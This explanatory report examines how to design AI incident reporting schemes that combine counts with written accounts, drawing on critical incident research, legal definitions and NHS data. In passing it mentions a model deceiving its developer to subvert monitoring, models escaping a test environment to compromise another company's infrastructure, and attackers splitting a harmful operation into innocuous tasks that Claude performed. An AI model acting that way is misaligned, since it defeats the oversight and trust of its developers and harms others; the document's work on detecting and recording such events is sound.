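# Designing AI incident reporting schemes that pair counts with written accounts

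## What these schemes record and where the method came from

An AI incident reporting scheme collects reports of harmful or nearly harmful behaviour by artificial intelligence systems. Regulators, companies, universities and charities can all run one. People filing a report usually answer set questions and describe what happened in ordinary prose on the same form. The answers can be counted, and the descriptions contain the detail an investigator needs to find a cause. The idea of deliberately pairing the two comes from customer research, which took its way of asking for stories from a wartime study of pilots.

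Laws and public databases define "incident" differently, so the table gives plain working definitions. Its examples are invented and all concern a city housing office that answers tenants' questions through a chatbot bought from a software company.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system's behaviour contributed to harm | The chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, and she loses her flat |
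| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because something stopped it | The chatbot gives the wrong deadline, but the tenant happens to appeal the same day |
| Positive event | A recorded event in which a person, a safeguard or the AI system acted so as to prevent or limit harm | A clerk reading transcripts spots the wrong deadline and phones the tenant in time |
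| Count | A number of events of a stated kind, over a stated period, by a stated rule | Six wrong deadlines in March, one for each conversation that contained the error |
| Account | The free-text description of an event in the reporter's own words | The tenant's three paragraphs on what she asked and what happened next |
| Field | A question with a fixed set or format of answers | "Did the user act on the answer? Yes / No / Don't know" |
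| Exposure | The amount of use in which events could have occurred | The 1,000 conversations about appeals in March |
| Developer | The organisation that builds the model or system (the European Union's AI Act says "provider") | The software company |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses the system in its own work or service | The housing office |
| Affected person | Anyone who suffers or witnesses the effect, whether or not they chose to use the system | The tenant, or her son, who never typed a word to the chatbot |

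The categories can overlap. When the clerk phones in time, the incident is a near miss because of the wrong deadline and a positive event because of the phone call.

Suppose the housing office logs six wrong deadlines in March and four in April. If the chatbot held 1,000 conversations about appeals in March and only 400 in April, the error rate rose from 0.6 to 1 per cent even though the count fell. The count also doesn't show whether the six errors came from one fault or six, or whether anybody lost a home. From the tenant's three paragraphs, the office learns which question she typed, what the chatbot answered and why she believed it, and a programmer might work out that the chatbot had mixed up two kinds of eviction notice. The paragraphs don't show whether she was the only one affected that week or one of fifty. They are also her version of events, and she has no way of knowing that the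 developer updated the model the night before.

### Flanagan's critical incident technique

John Flanagan, an American psychologist, developed the critical incident technique during the Second World War in the Aviation Psychology Program of the US Army Air Forces, to identify what effective pilots did. He asked combat veterans to report incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission. He also asked pilots to recall a time when they had felt disorientation or strong vertigo, and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, a guide for counselling researchers, reports that the resulting lists of behaviour served selection and training better than the vague descriptions used before. After the war Flanagan applied the method in industry and described it formally in *The critical incident technique* (1954).

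Flanagan built the method on two principles. A factual report of what somebody did is worth more than a rating or a general impression, and only behaviour that made a significant difference to the outcome belongs in the data. In a passage reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents* (2013), he defined the incidents as extreme behaviour, "either outstandingly effective or ineffective", and said he left out behaviour close to the average because observers identify it less accurately.

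AI schemes can easily miss accounts of what worked. A scheme that asks only what went wrong will collect reports of how a chatbot fails and very little about what catches the failures. People who write in unprompted may well report mostly failures too. *A content analysis of complaints and compliments* (Friman and Edvardsson, 2003) examined letters to a public transport company, of which 236 were complaints and 69 were compliments.

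A study using Flanagan's method has five steps. The researcher first states the aim of the activity under study, in words plain enough for respondents to use in picking out incidents. Woolsey, who was studying close same-sex friendships and family ties, started with "social support", the purpose that experts had suggested to her. She found it too vague and eventually asked for incidents that had significantly strengthened or deepened the bond. She describes this as one of the harder steps. The wording matters as much for a chatbot. A correct answer in a language the tenant cannot read is a success if the chatbot's aim is to give correct information, but a failure that belongs in the record if its aim is to let tenants act in time.

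The next step is to set rules for who may report, which situations count, and how large an effect an event must have had. Flanagan wanted first-hand observers and, where possible, recent events. He sized a study by the number of incidents, not people, and thought it might need as few as 100 or as many as 4,000, depending on how complex the data were. Woolsey recommends keeping a running tally of new kinds of behaviour and stopping when another 100 incidents add only two or three. She had planned 80 interviews and stopped after 70.

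Flanagan took full and precise details as a sign that a report was accurate, and vagueness as a sign that some of it might be wrong. This test is less reliable now that anyone with a language model can produce full and precise details about something that never happened, so an AI incident reporting scheme needs some check outside the written account, such as a log or a saved transcript.

Researchers usually collect the incidents by interviewing people. Woolsey's interviewers asked for an incident and then applied her criteria by checking whether the friends spent more time together afterwards, shared more activities and confided in each other more. The phrase "your best friend" irritated some men in the pilot interviews who had no single best friend, so she widened it to include a close friend. *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research* (Butterfield,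 Borgen and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of workers who coped well with change, with first interviews that averaged two and a half hours. The researchers kept an incident only if the worker could give an example of it or explain why it had mattered. If a worker said only that supportive colleagues had helped, the researcher asked about it again in a second interview. They also asked what had been absent but would have helped, and an AI scheme could use that question almost unchanged. A second interview is harder to copy because most web forms collect a report only once, and the scheme can't clarify a vague account unless it has asked for a way to reach the reporter.

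The researcher then sorts the incidents into groups that seem to belong together, keeping in mind how the results will be used. Woolsey copied her incidents onto cards and sorted them into piles, then started again because the piles lacked richness and distinctiveness. She calls the analysis the most difficult and frustrating part of the method and "necessarily subjective", though other judges can test whether they would reach similar conclusions.

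The last steps are interpretation and reporting, where counts are of limited use. Woolsey's sampling rules aim for complete coverage, with each salient type of respondent included in any proportion, because the study makes no quantitative comparisons. The result is a catalogue of behaviours that made a difference. If forty incidents fall under one heading and ten under another, the first kind did not necessarily happen four times as often, because respondents supplied the striking cases and nobody recorded the ordinary ones.

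### Joining incidents to ratings

Customer researchers, by contrast, started with general ratings of satisfaction and quality but knew little about the reasons for them. Gremler (2004), in *The Critical Incident Technique in Service Research*, reviewed 141 marketing studies that used Flanagan's method and traced its popularity to a 1990 paper by Bitner, Booms and Tetreault. They studied 700 service encounters in three industries and identified three kinds of employee behaviour that pleased or annoyed customers: how staff recovered from a failure, how they adapted to a customer's needs, and what they did spontaneously.

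Odekerken-Schröder, van Birgelen and colleagues (2000), in *Moments of sorrow and joy*, studied a professional service using both attribute-based measurement, in which customers score the service on a list of qualities, and incident-based measurement, in which they describe particular occasions. Combining the two explained short-term satisfaction better than either method alone. Negative incidents influenced satisfaction more than positive ones did, although attention to particular dimensions of quality could compensate for a negative incident. Incidents had no visible effect on long-term trust in the provider.

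This is a single study in a single setting, and its finding on trust deserves the least weight. In *Critical Incidents and the Impact of Satisfaction on Customer Share*, van Doorn and Verhoef (2008) found that negative incidents could destabilise long relationships with business customers, because customers who had stayed out of habit began to reassess the supplier. They measured the share of a customer's business that a supplier keeps rather than trust, so both findings may hold. Designers should still not assume that incidents leave long-run attitudes unchanged.

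Written accounts can also be used in a statistical model once somebody has coded them. Van Dolen and colleagues (2001), in *Affective consumer responses in service encounters*, classified the emotions in customers' accounts at three levels of detail, and the finest level explained most of the satisfaction. Irritation was especially damaging to satisfaction. A form with one box for "negative experience" would not have distinguished it from disappointment.

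Swedish research on public transport examined what a count of bad events measures, a question closer to the one a regulator faces. Several earlier studies had used the frequency of incidents as an indicator of overall satisfaction, and Friman and Gärling (2000), in *Frequency of negative critical incidents and satisfaction with public transport services*, examined whether this was valid. In her thesis, *Effects of Critical Incidents on Consumer Satisfaction*, Friman found that passengers who remembered more negative incidents were less satisfied overall, but that the effect came through their ratings of employee behaviour, reliability, simplicity and design. A passenger whose bus has come late four times rates its reliability lower, and this lowers her overall satisfaction. On this model, an incident that changes none of these ratings leaves overall satisfaction unchanged. The total is therefore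 hard to interpret without knowing which part of the service the incidents involved, and an AI scheme that counted events without recording what failed in each would have the same problem.

These incidents were also reported from memory. In an earlier study, *Perceived Service Quality Attributes in Public Transport*, Friman, Edvardsson and Gärling (1998) found that passengers remembered incidents involving vehicles, punctuality and traffic planning more often than incidents involving staff. Those things may have gone wrong more often, or they may have been easier to remember, and recall alone cannot show which. In *Critical incident techniques*, Edvardsson and Roos (2001) argue that nobody can tell how critical an incident was for a customer without understanding how people remember and judge incidents.

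### Customers and employees describe the same kind of failure

Chung-Herrera, Goldschmidt and Hoffman (2004), in *Customer and employee views of critical service incidents*, collected 1,512 incidents from customers and 390 from employees, and compared how the two groups saw service failures, their causes and the attempts to put them right. The two groups' views were fairly similar when the firm had put the failure right well, but diverged when it had done so badly. This is awkward for anyone running a reporting scheme, because a regulator most needs to know what happened in the cases that ended badly.

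The choice of reporter can also determine which categories exist. Gremler notes that when Bitner, Booms and Mohr repeated the 1990 exercise with employees in 1994, they found a fourth kind of behaviour in addition to the original three. This was coping, or how staff deal with problem customers. Customers had not reported themselves as the problem. The same could happen with the housing chatbot. The software company might write that a user ignored the warning on the screen, the housing office that the product did not do what the contract promised, and the tenant that she asked a simple question and believed the answer. All three may be honest. A scheme that heard only from developers could end up with a large category for user error and none for misleading confidence, and its totals would not show that anything was missing.

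### Three assumptions that do not carry over

Customer researchers choose their respondents, so they can report how many did not answer. Friman (2004), in *Implementing Quality Improvements in Public Transport*, drew representative samples from 13 Swedish regions before and after service improvements, and 54 per cent responded. An AI incident scheme mostly depends on the reports people submit. The reporting probability, the chance that somebody notices an event and reports it, is unknown, and it surely differs between a developer with a legal duty to report and a tenant who has never heard of the scheme, so ten reports could mean ten events or ten thousand. Asking for a written account probably reduces reporting further because, as Gremler observes, people may not be willing to take the time to write a complete one.

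A bus passenger also knows that she took the bus, whereas a job applicant whom a model ranked near the bottom may know only that she got no interview. She can describe the rejection at first hand, as Flanagan's method requires, but not the model's behaviour that led to it, and she has no reason to report it to an AI scheme. The employer and the developer know that a model was used, but they may never learn how the rejection affected her.

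Customer research explains satisfaction, and the customer is the final authority on whether she is satisfied. She may not know, however, that she has been harmed. Friman and Gärling define a critical incident as an encounter that differs, for better or worse, from what the customer expected. A tenant who gets a quick, polite and wrong deadline from a chatbot has had the encounter she expected, so in a survey that afternoon she will report no incident and may give the chatbot full marks. In the study by Odekerken-Schröder and colleagues, good service elsewhere could offset the effect of a bad incident on satisfaction, but courtesy afterwards won't return a flat the tenant lost because of the wrong deadline. A scheme for AI harm therefore has to record what happened to the person as well as what she thought of the service, and it needs evidence beyond the reporter's own opinion.

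## Deciding what counts as one event

Before anyone drafts a form, the designer has to decide which events to record and what counts as one event. Published definitions help with the first decision but very little with the second.

In an invented example, a software company updates a chatbot that answers patients' questions for medical clinics, and the updated chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine. Three clinic groups run the chatbot. It generates the wrong advice for 443 patients. A nurse or an automatic filter stops the message for 31 of them, and the other 412 receive it. Nine of the 412 act on the advice, and two of the nine need hospital treatment.

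### Which events qualify

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published one of the broader official definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm may follow directly or indirectly from the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems. The definition sets no minimum severity and includes psychological harm and harm from misuse. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Hazards include near misses, but also circumstances such as a known weakness that nothing has yet triggered.

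The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The part on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so on a literal reading a small breach counts while a mild illness does not. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. Providers of "high-risk" systems must report these incidents, but according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the main obligations for those systems begin only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The clinic chatbot might be high-risk if it formed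 part of a medical device.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to a much smaller group, the developers of the most capable "frontier" models. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A theft of weights that hurts nobody falls outside the definition. The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

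New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars of damage.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, defines incidents broadly. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, a reporter does not have to prove that the system caused it.

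| Definition | What must have happened | Do near misses count? | The wrong medicine advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm of a listed kind, however slight | No, they are "AI hazards" | A hazard until a patient comes to harm, then an incident |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm or disruption, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No | Counts if the two patients' harm is serious and the chatbot is high-risk |
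| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk, or deception that raises such a risk | Only through the deception clause | Does not count |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes | Counts even if a nurse stops every message |

A scheme can admit events of every severity and store severity as a separate field, rather than adopt one of these definitions as its entry rule. Its staff can then search for the EU's serious incidents or the OECD's incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets up its severity question this way, with answers that run from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. A scheme that does this must still decide whether to admit events without harm.

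### The dispute over near misses

The chatbot made the same mistake for the patient whose message the nurse stopped and for the patient who went to hospital. If a scheme only accepts reports of harm, the people running it learn of the mistake only after somebody is ill. If nurses and filters had caught all 443 messages, nothing would have qualified under the EU definition, and the next clinic to install the update might have had no nurse reading the messages.

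Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Sidhu and colleagues also cite an argument by editors of the AI Incident Database that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate, so a scheme that admits only grave events may miss them.

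The main counterargument is the work of writing and reading each report. The receiving authority's load is heaviest where its staff review reports by hand. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon favour collecting small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. But they concede that overly broad criteria for compulsory reports may produce low-value reports that lead to no action, and that the burden can be significant for small organisations.

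Chatbots make this worse. Aircraft rarely pass too close to each other, and when they do, the crews know it was dangerous. A chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a month might give thousands of slightly wrong answers, and with enough imagination a reporter could call almost any of them a plausible route to harm. The OECD's test of what "could plausibly lead" to harm sets no cutoff for which ones to report.

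The number of near misses is also noisy, because it rises when people look harder for them. A clinic group that reads its transcripts will find near misses, while one that never looks will report none and appear safer. A regulator who ranked clinic groups by this number would penalize the careful ones.

These objections are good reasons not to demand a full report of every near miss, but weaker reasons to keep near misses out of the record. Frase and Dixon recommend several clearly defined triggers, each with its own timeline and required information, so a near miss could have a short form. A narrow test would keep the numbers down. The reporter would have to name the harm that would have followed and whatever prevented it. "The chatbot told a patient to double her dose, and a nurse phoned before she took it" would pass, but "The chatbot was vague about side effects" would not. For common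 small errors, a deployer would learn more from checking a random sample of transcripts than from asking people to report each one. Whatever the test, the scheme should count near misses separately and not add them to the number of incidents.

The deception clause in California's law is a different compromise, in which legislators named one harmless event they considered alarming in itself rather than admitting near misses in general. A developer knows what to look for, and few reports will be trivial. But such a list contains only the warnings that somebody foresaw, and the wording still leaves a lot to judgement. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, recall that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another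 AI company. Whether a case like that meets California's clause would depend on whether the models deceived their developer on the way out, what the evaluation was designed to elicit, and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk. Nobody could settle those points from a tick-box without a written account and the logs.

### What adds one to the total

If the clinic event qualifies under the scheme's rule, it could add 1, 3, 412, 9 or 2 to the annual total, depending on what the scheme counts as one event.

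| Unit of counting | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1 | How many things does somebody have to fix? |
| Deployment | 3 | How many organisations have to do something about it? |
| Person exposed | 412 | How many people received the bad advice and may need a warning? |
| Person who acted | 9 | How many people changed what they did because of it? |
| Person harmed | 2 | How many people were hurt badly enough to need hospital? |

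Counting by a sixth unit, messages generated, gives 443. This figure measures the chatbot's behaviour before any nurse or filter stepped in, so it would be useful to a programmer comparing two versions of the software.

All of these totals are correct, but each has a weakness when reported alone. Counting faults gives a bug that hurt two patients the same weight as one that hurt two thousand. It also requires knowing the cause. In the first week, three clinic groups might file three reports about what look like separate problems, and only the developer may be able to trace them to one update. Counting deployments makes the total depend on company structure. If two of the clinic groups merged, the total would fall from 3 to 2, though no patient would be better off.

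If the unit is people exposed, popular products dominate the count. A trivial error in a chatbot with a million users would count for far more than a fatal one in a system that serves a single ward. The number who acted is closer to what matters, but the clinics can learn it only by asking the 412 people exposed. The number harmed is what most people would care about, but it is small, becomes known late and depends heavily on luck. Here it is also a minimum, because some of the other seven patients who acted on the advice may have been ill at home without telling anyone.

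Two regulators with identical clinics could therefore publish 1 and 412 for the same month, and a reader comparing the figures would be badly misled. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread over many people or many deployments of one model. The legal definitions don't help, because the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a kind of "incident" and leaves that word undefined, as do the two American state laws.

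The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor whose unit is a cluster of news articles about the same event. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software adds new articles to a cluster for four days, and later articles are likely to be wrongly counted as a separate event. If the second patient left hospital ten days after the first stories and gave an interview, the clinic fault could become two events. Each cluster takes the label that fits most of its articles, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read like hazard stories. This could easily happen if reporters wrote two of them before anyone knew about the hospital cases. The OECD's page gives the monitor's daily output as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 on average in another. The monitor is useful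 for following press coverage of AI harm, but its totals are a poor guide to how many faults there were or how many people they hurt.

### One record per fault

No single unit is enough, so the scheme should store several separately. A workable rule is to open one record for each underlying fault, link it to a record for each deployment in which the fault appeared, and store the numbers of people exposed and harmed as fields.

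The most practical definition of a fault, for staff without engineering training, is whatever a single correction would have removed. Withdrawing the update would have prevented all 443 wrong messages, so there is one fault. If one clinic group had also switched off its filter, that would be a contributing factor in that group's linked record, since restoring the filter would not have stopped the chatbot from producing the advice. A scheme could count it as a second fault, but then nearly every serious event would have several faults, because serious events tend to involve more than one failure.

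For the clinic example, the main record holds the chatbot's version, a description of the wrong advice and the relevant dates. Each of the three linked records holds one clinic group's figures for messages generated, stopped and received, and for patients who acted and patients harmed. The database should calculate the totals in the main record from the linked records. If the developer enters 412 and the clinics also report their shares of that total, somebody will eventually add them together and publish 824. The totals also need a note that a patient registered with two of the clinic groups would be counted twice. Accounts by patients and nurses belong in the linked record for the clinic group concerned, where an investigator can compare them with that group's logs. Staff record each group's report as a provisional fault until somebody finds the common cause, then merge the records.

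Sidhu and colleagues suggest making details such as the number of users harmed optional, or leaving them for a follow-up, because they may be difficult to assess at the time of the first report. But optional questions tend to stay empty. In the framework by Perset and colleagues, only seven of the 29 items are compulsory, and neither the quantity of harm nor the breadth of deployment is among them. A regulator using it could collect 500 complete records without knowing whether they concerned 500 people or 50,000. It would be better to require an answer and accept "not yet known" as one. Sidhu and colleagues describe a system in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would work for numbers of people.

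The European Commission's reporting template has an "end date" with no formal definition. Sidhu and colleagues observe that it could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the clinic these could be weeks apart, because a patient who had written the advice down might keep following it after the company withdrew the update. The record should have a separate field for each date.

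The scheme should publish these figures together: 1 fault, 3 deployments, 412 people exposed, 9 who acted, 2 harmed. This is clumsier than a single headline number, and journalists will still pick one, but the others will be on the same line.

### Where the rule comes under strain

**Slow and cumulative harm.** Suppose the chatbot's advice were always a little too reassuring but never plainly wrong, so that over a year patients put off appointments by a week or two. No single conversation would look like an incident. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their definition partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as something "sudden", which appears to exclude such cases.

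Under the rule, staff can easily record this kind of harm as one fault with a start date, an end date and an estimated number of people. But no patient or nurse has an event to report, so no report would prompt staff to open the record. They would have to look for a pattern by periodically reviewing minor reports, or compare delays at these clinics with delays at clinics that don't use the chatbot. The number harmed would then be a statistical estimate, and nobody could identify the individual patients.

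Deliberate misuse can also be cumulative. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes an attack disclosed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The attackers, who had links to a state, split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and Claude carried them out without the context that would have shown their purpose. The paper argues that the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 focuses on single occurrences, so the attack would not clearly be reportable under it. A scheme that counted tasks would either miss the attack or count it thousands of times. It makes more sense to open one record for the whole campaign, with a linked record for each organisation attacked.

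**Recurrence after a fix.** The company withdraws the update, and two months later a new version gives the same wrong advice. Under the one-correction test this is a new fault, because the original correction did not prevent it, and the scheme should open a second record linked to the first. If the advice persists at one clinic group only because that group never installed the fix, the original fault continues and the old record stays open.

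The test works only if the scheme, not the developer, decides when a record closes. A developer who wanted a low total would have reason to keep the first record open indefinitely and count each return of the problem as part of it. The scheme should close a record once the fix has been confirmed and a set period has passed without new cases. The OECD monitor's four days suit the news cycle but are far too short for medicine, where patients may fall ill weeks later. A waiting period of a few months would suit the clinics better, although any figure is a compromise.

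**Harm from several systems.** Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. Whether trading programs of that period were AI is debatable, since the OECD's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its output, but the counting problem is the same either way.

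In the fuel market, every algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, leaving no faulty component to correct. The scheme can instead open one record for the interaction between the algorithms and link it to a record for each system involved, rather than for each deployment. Perset and Aranda's definition already covers harm from the interaction of two or more AI systems, and the later OECD framework has a box for it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the Commission's draft assumes a single system behind each incident, and a form built on that assumption would force the reporter to blame one system.

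The people fields are less useful here. Everyone who bought petrol was exposed, and the harm was a few cents a litre, so an estimate of the total overpayment would be more informative than a count of drivers. It is also unclear who would file the report, because each petrol company sees only its own prices and software, and drivers see only that fuel has become more expensive. The scheme's staff, or a competition authority with every company's prices, would probably have to open the record.

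## Recording events that went well

In the invented clinic example, almost any reporting scheme would record the two patients who went to hospital, but probably none would record the 31 messages that a nurse or a filter stopped. Those messages are the best evidence of whether the clinics' safeguards work, so a scheme needs a place to record positive events.

An event counts as positive only if a person or a system acted to prevent or limit harm. For example, a filter might block a message telling a patient to double her dose, or a nurse reading transcripts might spot the wrong advice and phone her in time. The AI system itself can also act, as when a patient mentions chest pain and the chatbot stops the conversation and alerts staff. The act doesn't have to prevent all the harm, so an event still counts if a pharmacist notices the mistake after the patient has taken two tablets.

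The scheme should not collect reports of ordinary success. Most of a chatbot's conversations go well, and reports of them would bury everything else. They would also add nothing, because the logs already give the number of conversations, which belongs in the record as exposure. Flanagan left out average behaviour too. The test for near misses, in which the reporter names the harm and whatever prevented it, also works for positive events, except that luck doesn't qualify. It would be hard to say, for example, what harm a correct answer about opening hours had prevented. A patient who reads the wrong message, doubts it and rings the clinic has done something worth recording, but one who never opens it has only been lucky.

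Filters need an extra check because they also block correct messages, and a log of blocked messages doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked messages before the scheme counts any of them as successes.

### Good care in the NHS

England's National Health Service already gives staff a separate form for good events. Its Learn from Patient Safety Events service began in July 2021 and replaced a system that recorded only incidents. Recording is largely voluntary, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*, and patients and the public can also use the service.

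People recording a patient safety event choose one of four types: incident, risk, outcome or good care. An incident is something unexpected or unintended that harmed a patient or could have done. A risk is a danger that has not yet affected anyone, and an outcome is a poor result that may or may not have come from an incident. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines good care as "an example of good care that can be learned from", which is much looser than the test above.

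Each type has its own questions. The software supplier InPhase (2022) listed them for version 5 of the service, which most organisations still used in early 2026. The incident list has well over 100 questions, though many appear only after particular answers. The good care list has about 20. For good care, the reporter describes what happened, how the good practice came to light and how others could repeat it.

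| Event type | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 | Share, January to March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 829,985 | 804,069 | 96.96% |
| Good care | 11,888 | 11,381 | 1.37% |
| Risk | 8,746 | 9,230 | 1.11% |
| Outcome | 4,916 | 4,620 | 0.56% |
| Total | 855,535 | 829,300 | |

NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) and *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) each report about 70 recorded incidents for every recorded example of good care.

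The small number of good care records doesn't show that good care is rare, because the service counts only what people record. Part of the gap between recorded incidents and recorded good care comes from a filing rule. The NHS England guidance tells staff to record a near miss as an incident with no harm, and to describe in the free text how somebody protected the patient. One of its examples is a medicine stored at the wrong temperature, which staff picked out for a patient but did not give because someone noticed the problem. An AI scheme should record such an event as a positive one, but the NHS counts it among the 804,069 incidents. In the latest quarter 473,479 incidents, 64 per cent of those with a harm grade, caused no physical harm. The published totals don't show how many of these patients avoided harm because staff acted quickly and how many were lucky.

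The rest of the gap is probably because people have little reason to fill in the form when care goes well. Some incidents must be reported by law, and a worried nurse has her own motive for reporting others, but neither reason applies to good care.

### Do positive reports add anything?

Friman and Edvardsson compared the 236 complaints and 69 compliments sent to the public transport company. They found that reliability featured more often in the complaints, while the way employees treated customers featured more often in the compliments. If the same pattern held for AI, incident reports would mostly describe the chatbot's errors and positive reports would mostly describe the people around it, so a scheme that took only incident reports would gather little information about the nurses. A sample of 69 compliments to one company is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to collect both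 kinds of report.

Staff in the children's intensive care unit at Birmingham Children's Hospital started Learning from Excellence, a scheme for reporting what goes well, in 2014. Anyone on the unit can fill in a short online form about a colleague's good work, and the colleague receives it by email, typically within a day. A small team follows up selected reports with a conversation about how to make the good practice more common.

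By 2017 this one unit, with 31 beds and 370 staff, produced 50 to 100 reports a month. In early 2026, national records of good care averaged at most about 18 a month for each of England's 205 NHS trusts. The years and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the national share is low because staff lack a reason to report, and that a short form and a quick reply can give them one.

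It is less clear whether the reports improve care. In a 2016 survey of the Birmingham scheme, 93 per cent of staff agreed that it could improve morale and 87 per cent that it could improve the quality of care. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles on such tools, few of which looked at patient outcomes.

Jones, Isaac and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, measured changes in prescribing. For six months in 2017, the Birmingham team used excellence reports to praise staff who prescribed antibiotics to a "gold standard" or gave new ones promptly. They sent 554 reports and held 76 follow-up interviews. Compared with the same months of 2016, use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed per day, and use of meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic,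 fell by 17.6 per cent. Gold-standard prescribing rose from 46 to 73 per cent over the project. Hospital infections did not change significantly.

Staff did not improve on one target, recording the time of the decision to treat, which they did in 47 per cent of cases throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that praise for this target was spread too thinly, across roughly 300 staff rather than the 30 or so who prescribe. The study took place in a single unit, without random assignment, and some of the improvement may have come from staff knowing they were being checked. The project team also wrote the reports itself, so the study is better evidence for praising specific behaviour than for relying on voluntary reports.

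A more recent study, *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), followed a Norwegian recovery unit for 16 months after it adopted the scheme and compared it with an intensive care unit that had not. Staff surveys showed slight improvements in work engagement, teamwork and working conditions and a slight decline in safety climate, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small benefit because the two units were poorly matched, the recovery unit started with high scores, and the survey had no question about learning from success. The nurses also said that colleagues who never received a report could feel unappreciated or jealous, which was partly why the unit stopped reading a successful case aloud before each shift.

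This dispute matters less for an AI scheme than for a hospital, because the scheme needs positive reports to show which safeguards work, not to raise morale. These studies did not set out to measure which safeguards work. The closest precedent may be "Save of the month", one of the tools in the review by Birkeli and colleagues. Staff on an acute medical ward met to ask why care had worked well in a particular case, and tried to make those conditions more reliable. The ward's cardiac arrest rate fell by more than half. A before-and-after figure from one ward can't show that the meetings caused the fall, but an AI scheme should ask the same question about its own rescues.

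### Working out a catch rate

In the clinic example, the safeguards stopped 31 of the 443 wrong messages, a catch rate of 7.0 per cent. A list of harms would not have shown this poor result. It would contain the same two patients if the chatbot had generated 4,412 wrong messages and the safeguards had stopped 4,000 of them, or about 91 per cent. The clinics need better safeguards in the first case, whereas in the second the safeguards are doing well and the chatbot is the urgent problem.

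A list of catches would not be enough either, because 31 means little without the 443. The second number has to come from searching the logs, once somebody knows what the wrong advice looks like. If the search misses messages that worded the advice differently, the catch rate will look better than it was.

The 31 catches also need to be split by safeguard. If the filter checked every message first and stopped 20, its catch rate would be 4.5 per cent. The nurses would then have had 423 messages left to find, and their 11 catches would be a rate of 2.6 per cent. A clinic manager deciding whether to pay for transcript reading needs the nurses' own rate and the number of transcripts they had time to read.

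All 31 cases are both near misses and positive events, because a nurse or a filter acted before any harm followed. The two labels often go together, but not always:

| What happened | Near miss? | Positive event? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or nurse stopped the message | Yes | Yes |
| The patient received the message but never opened it | Yes | No |
| The patient fell ill after one dose, and a pharmacist stopped her taking more | No, an incident | Yes |
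| The patient fell ill, and nobody noticed until she reached hospital | No, an incident | No |

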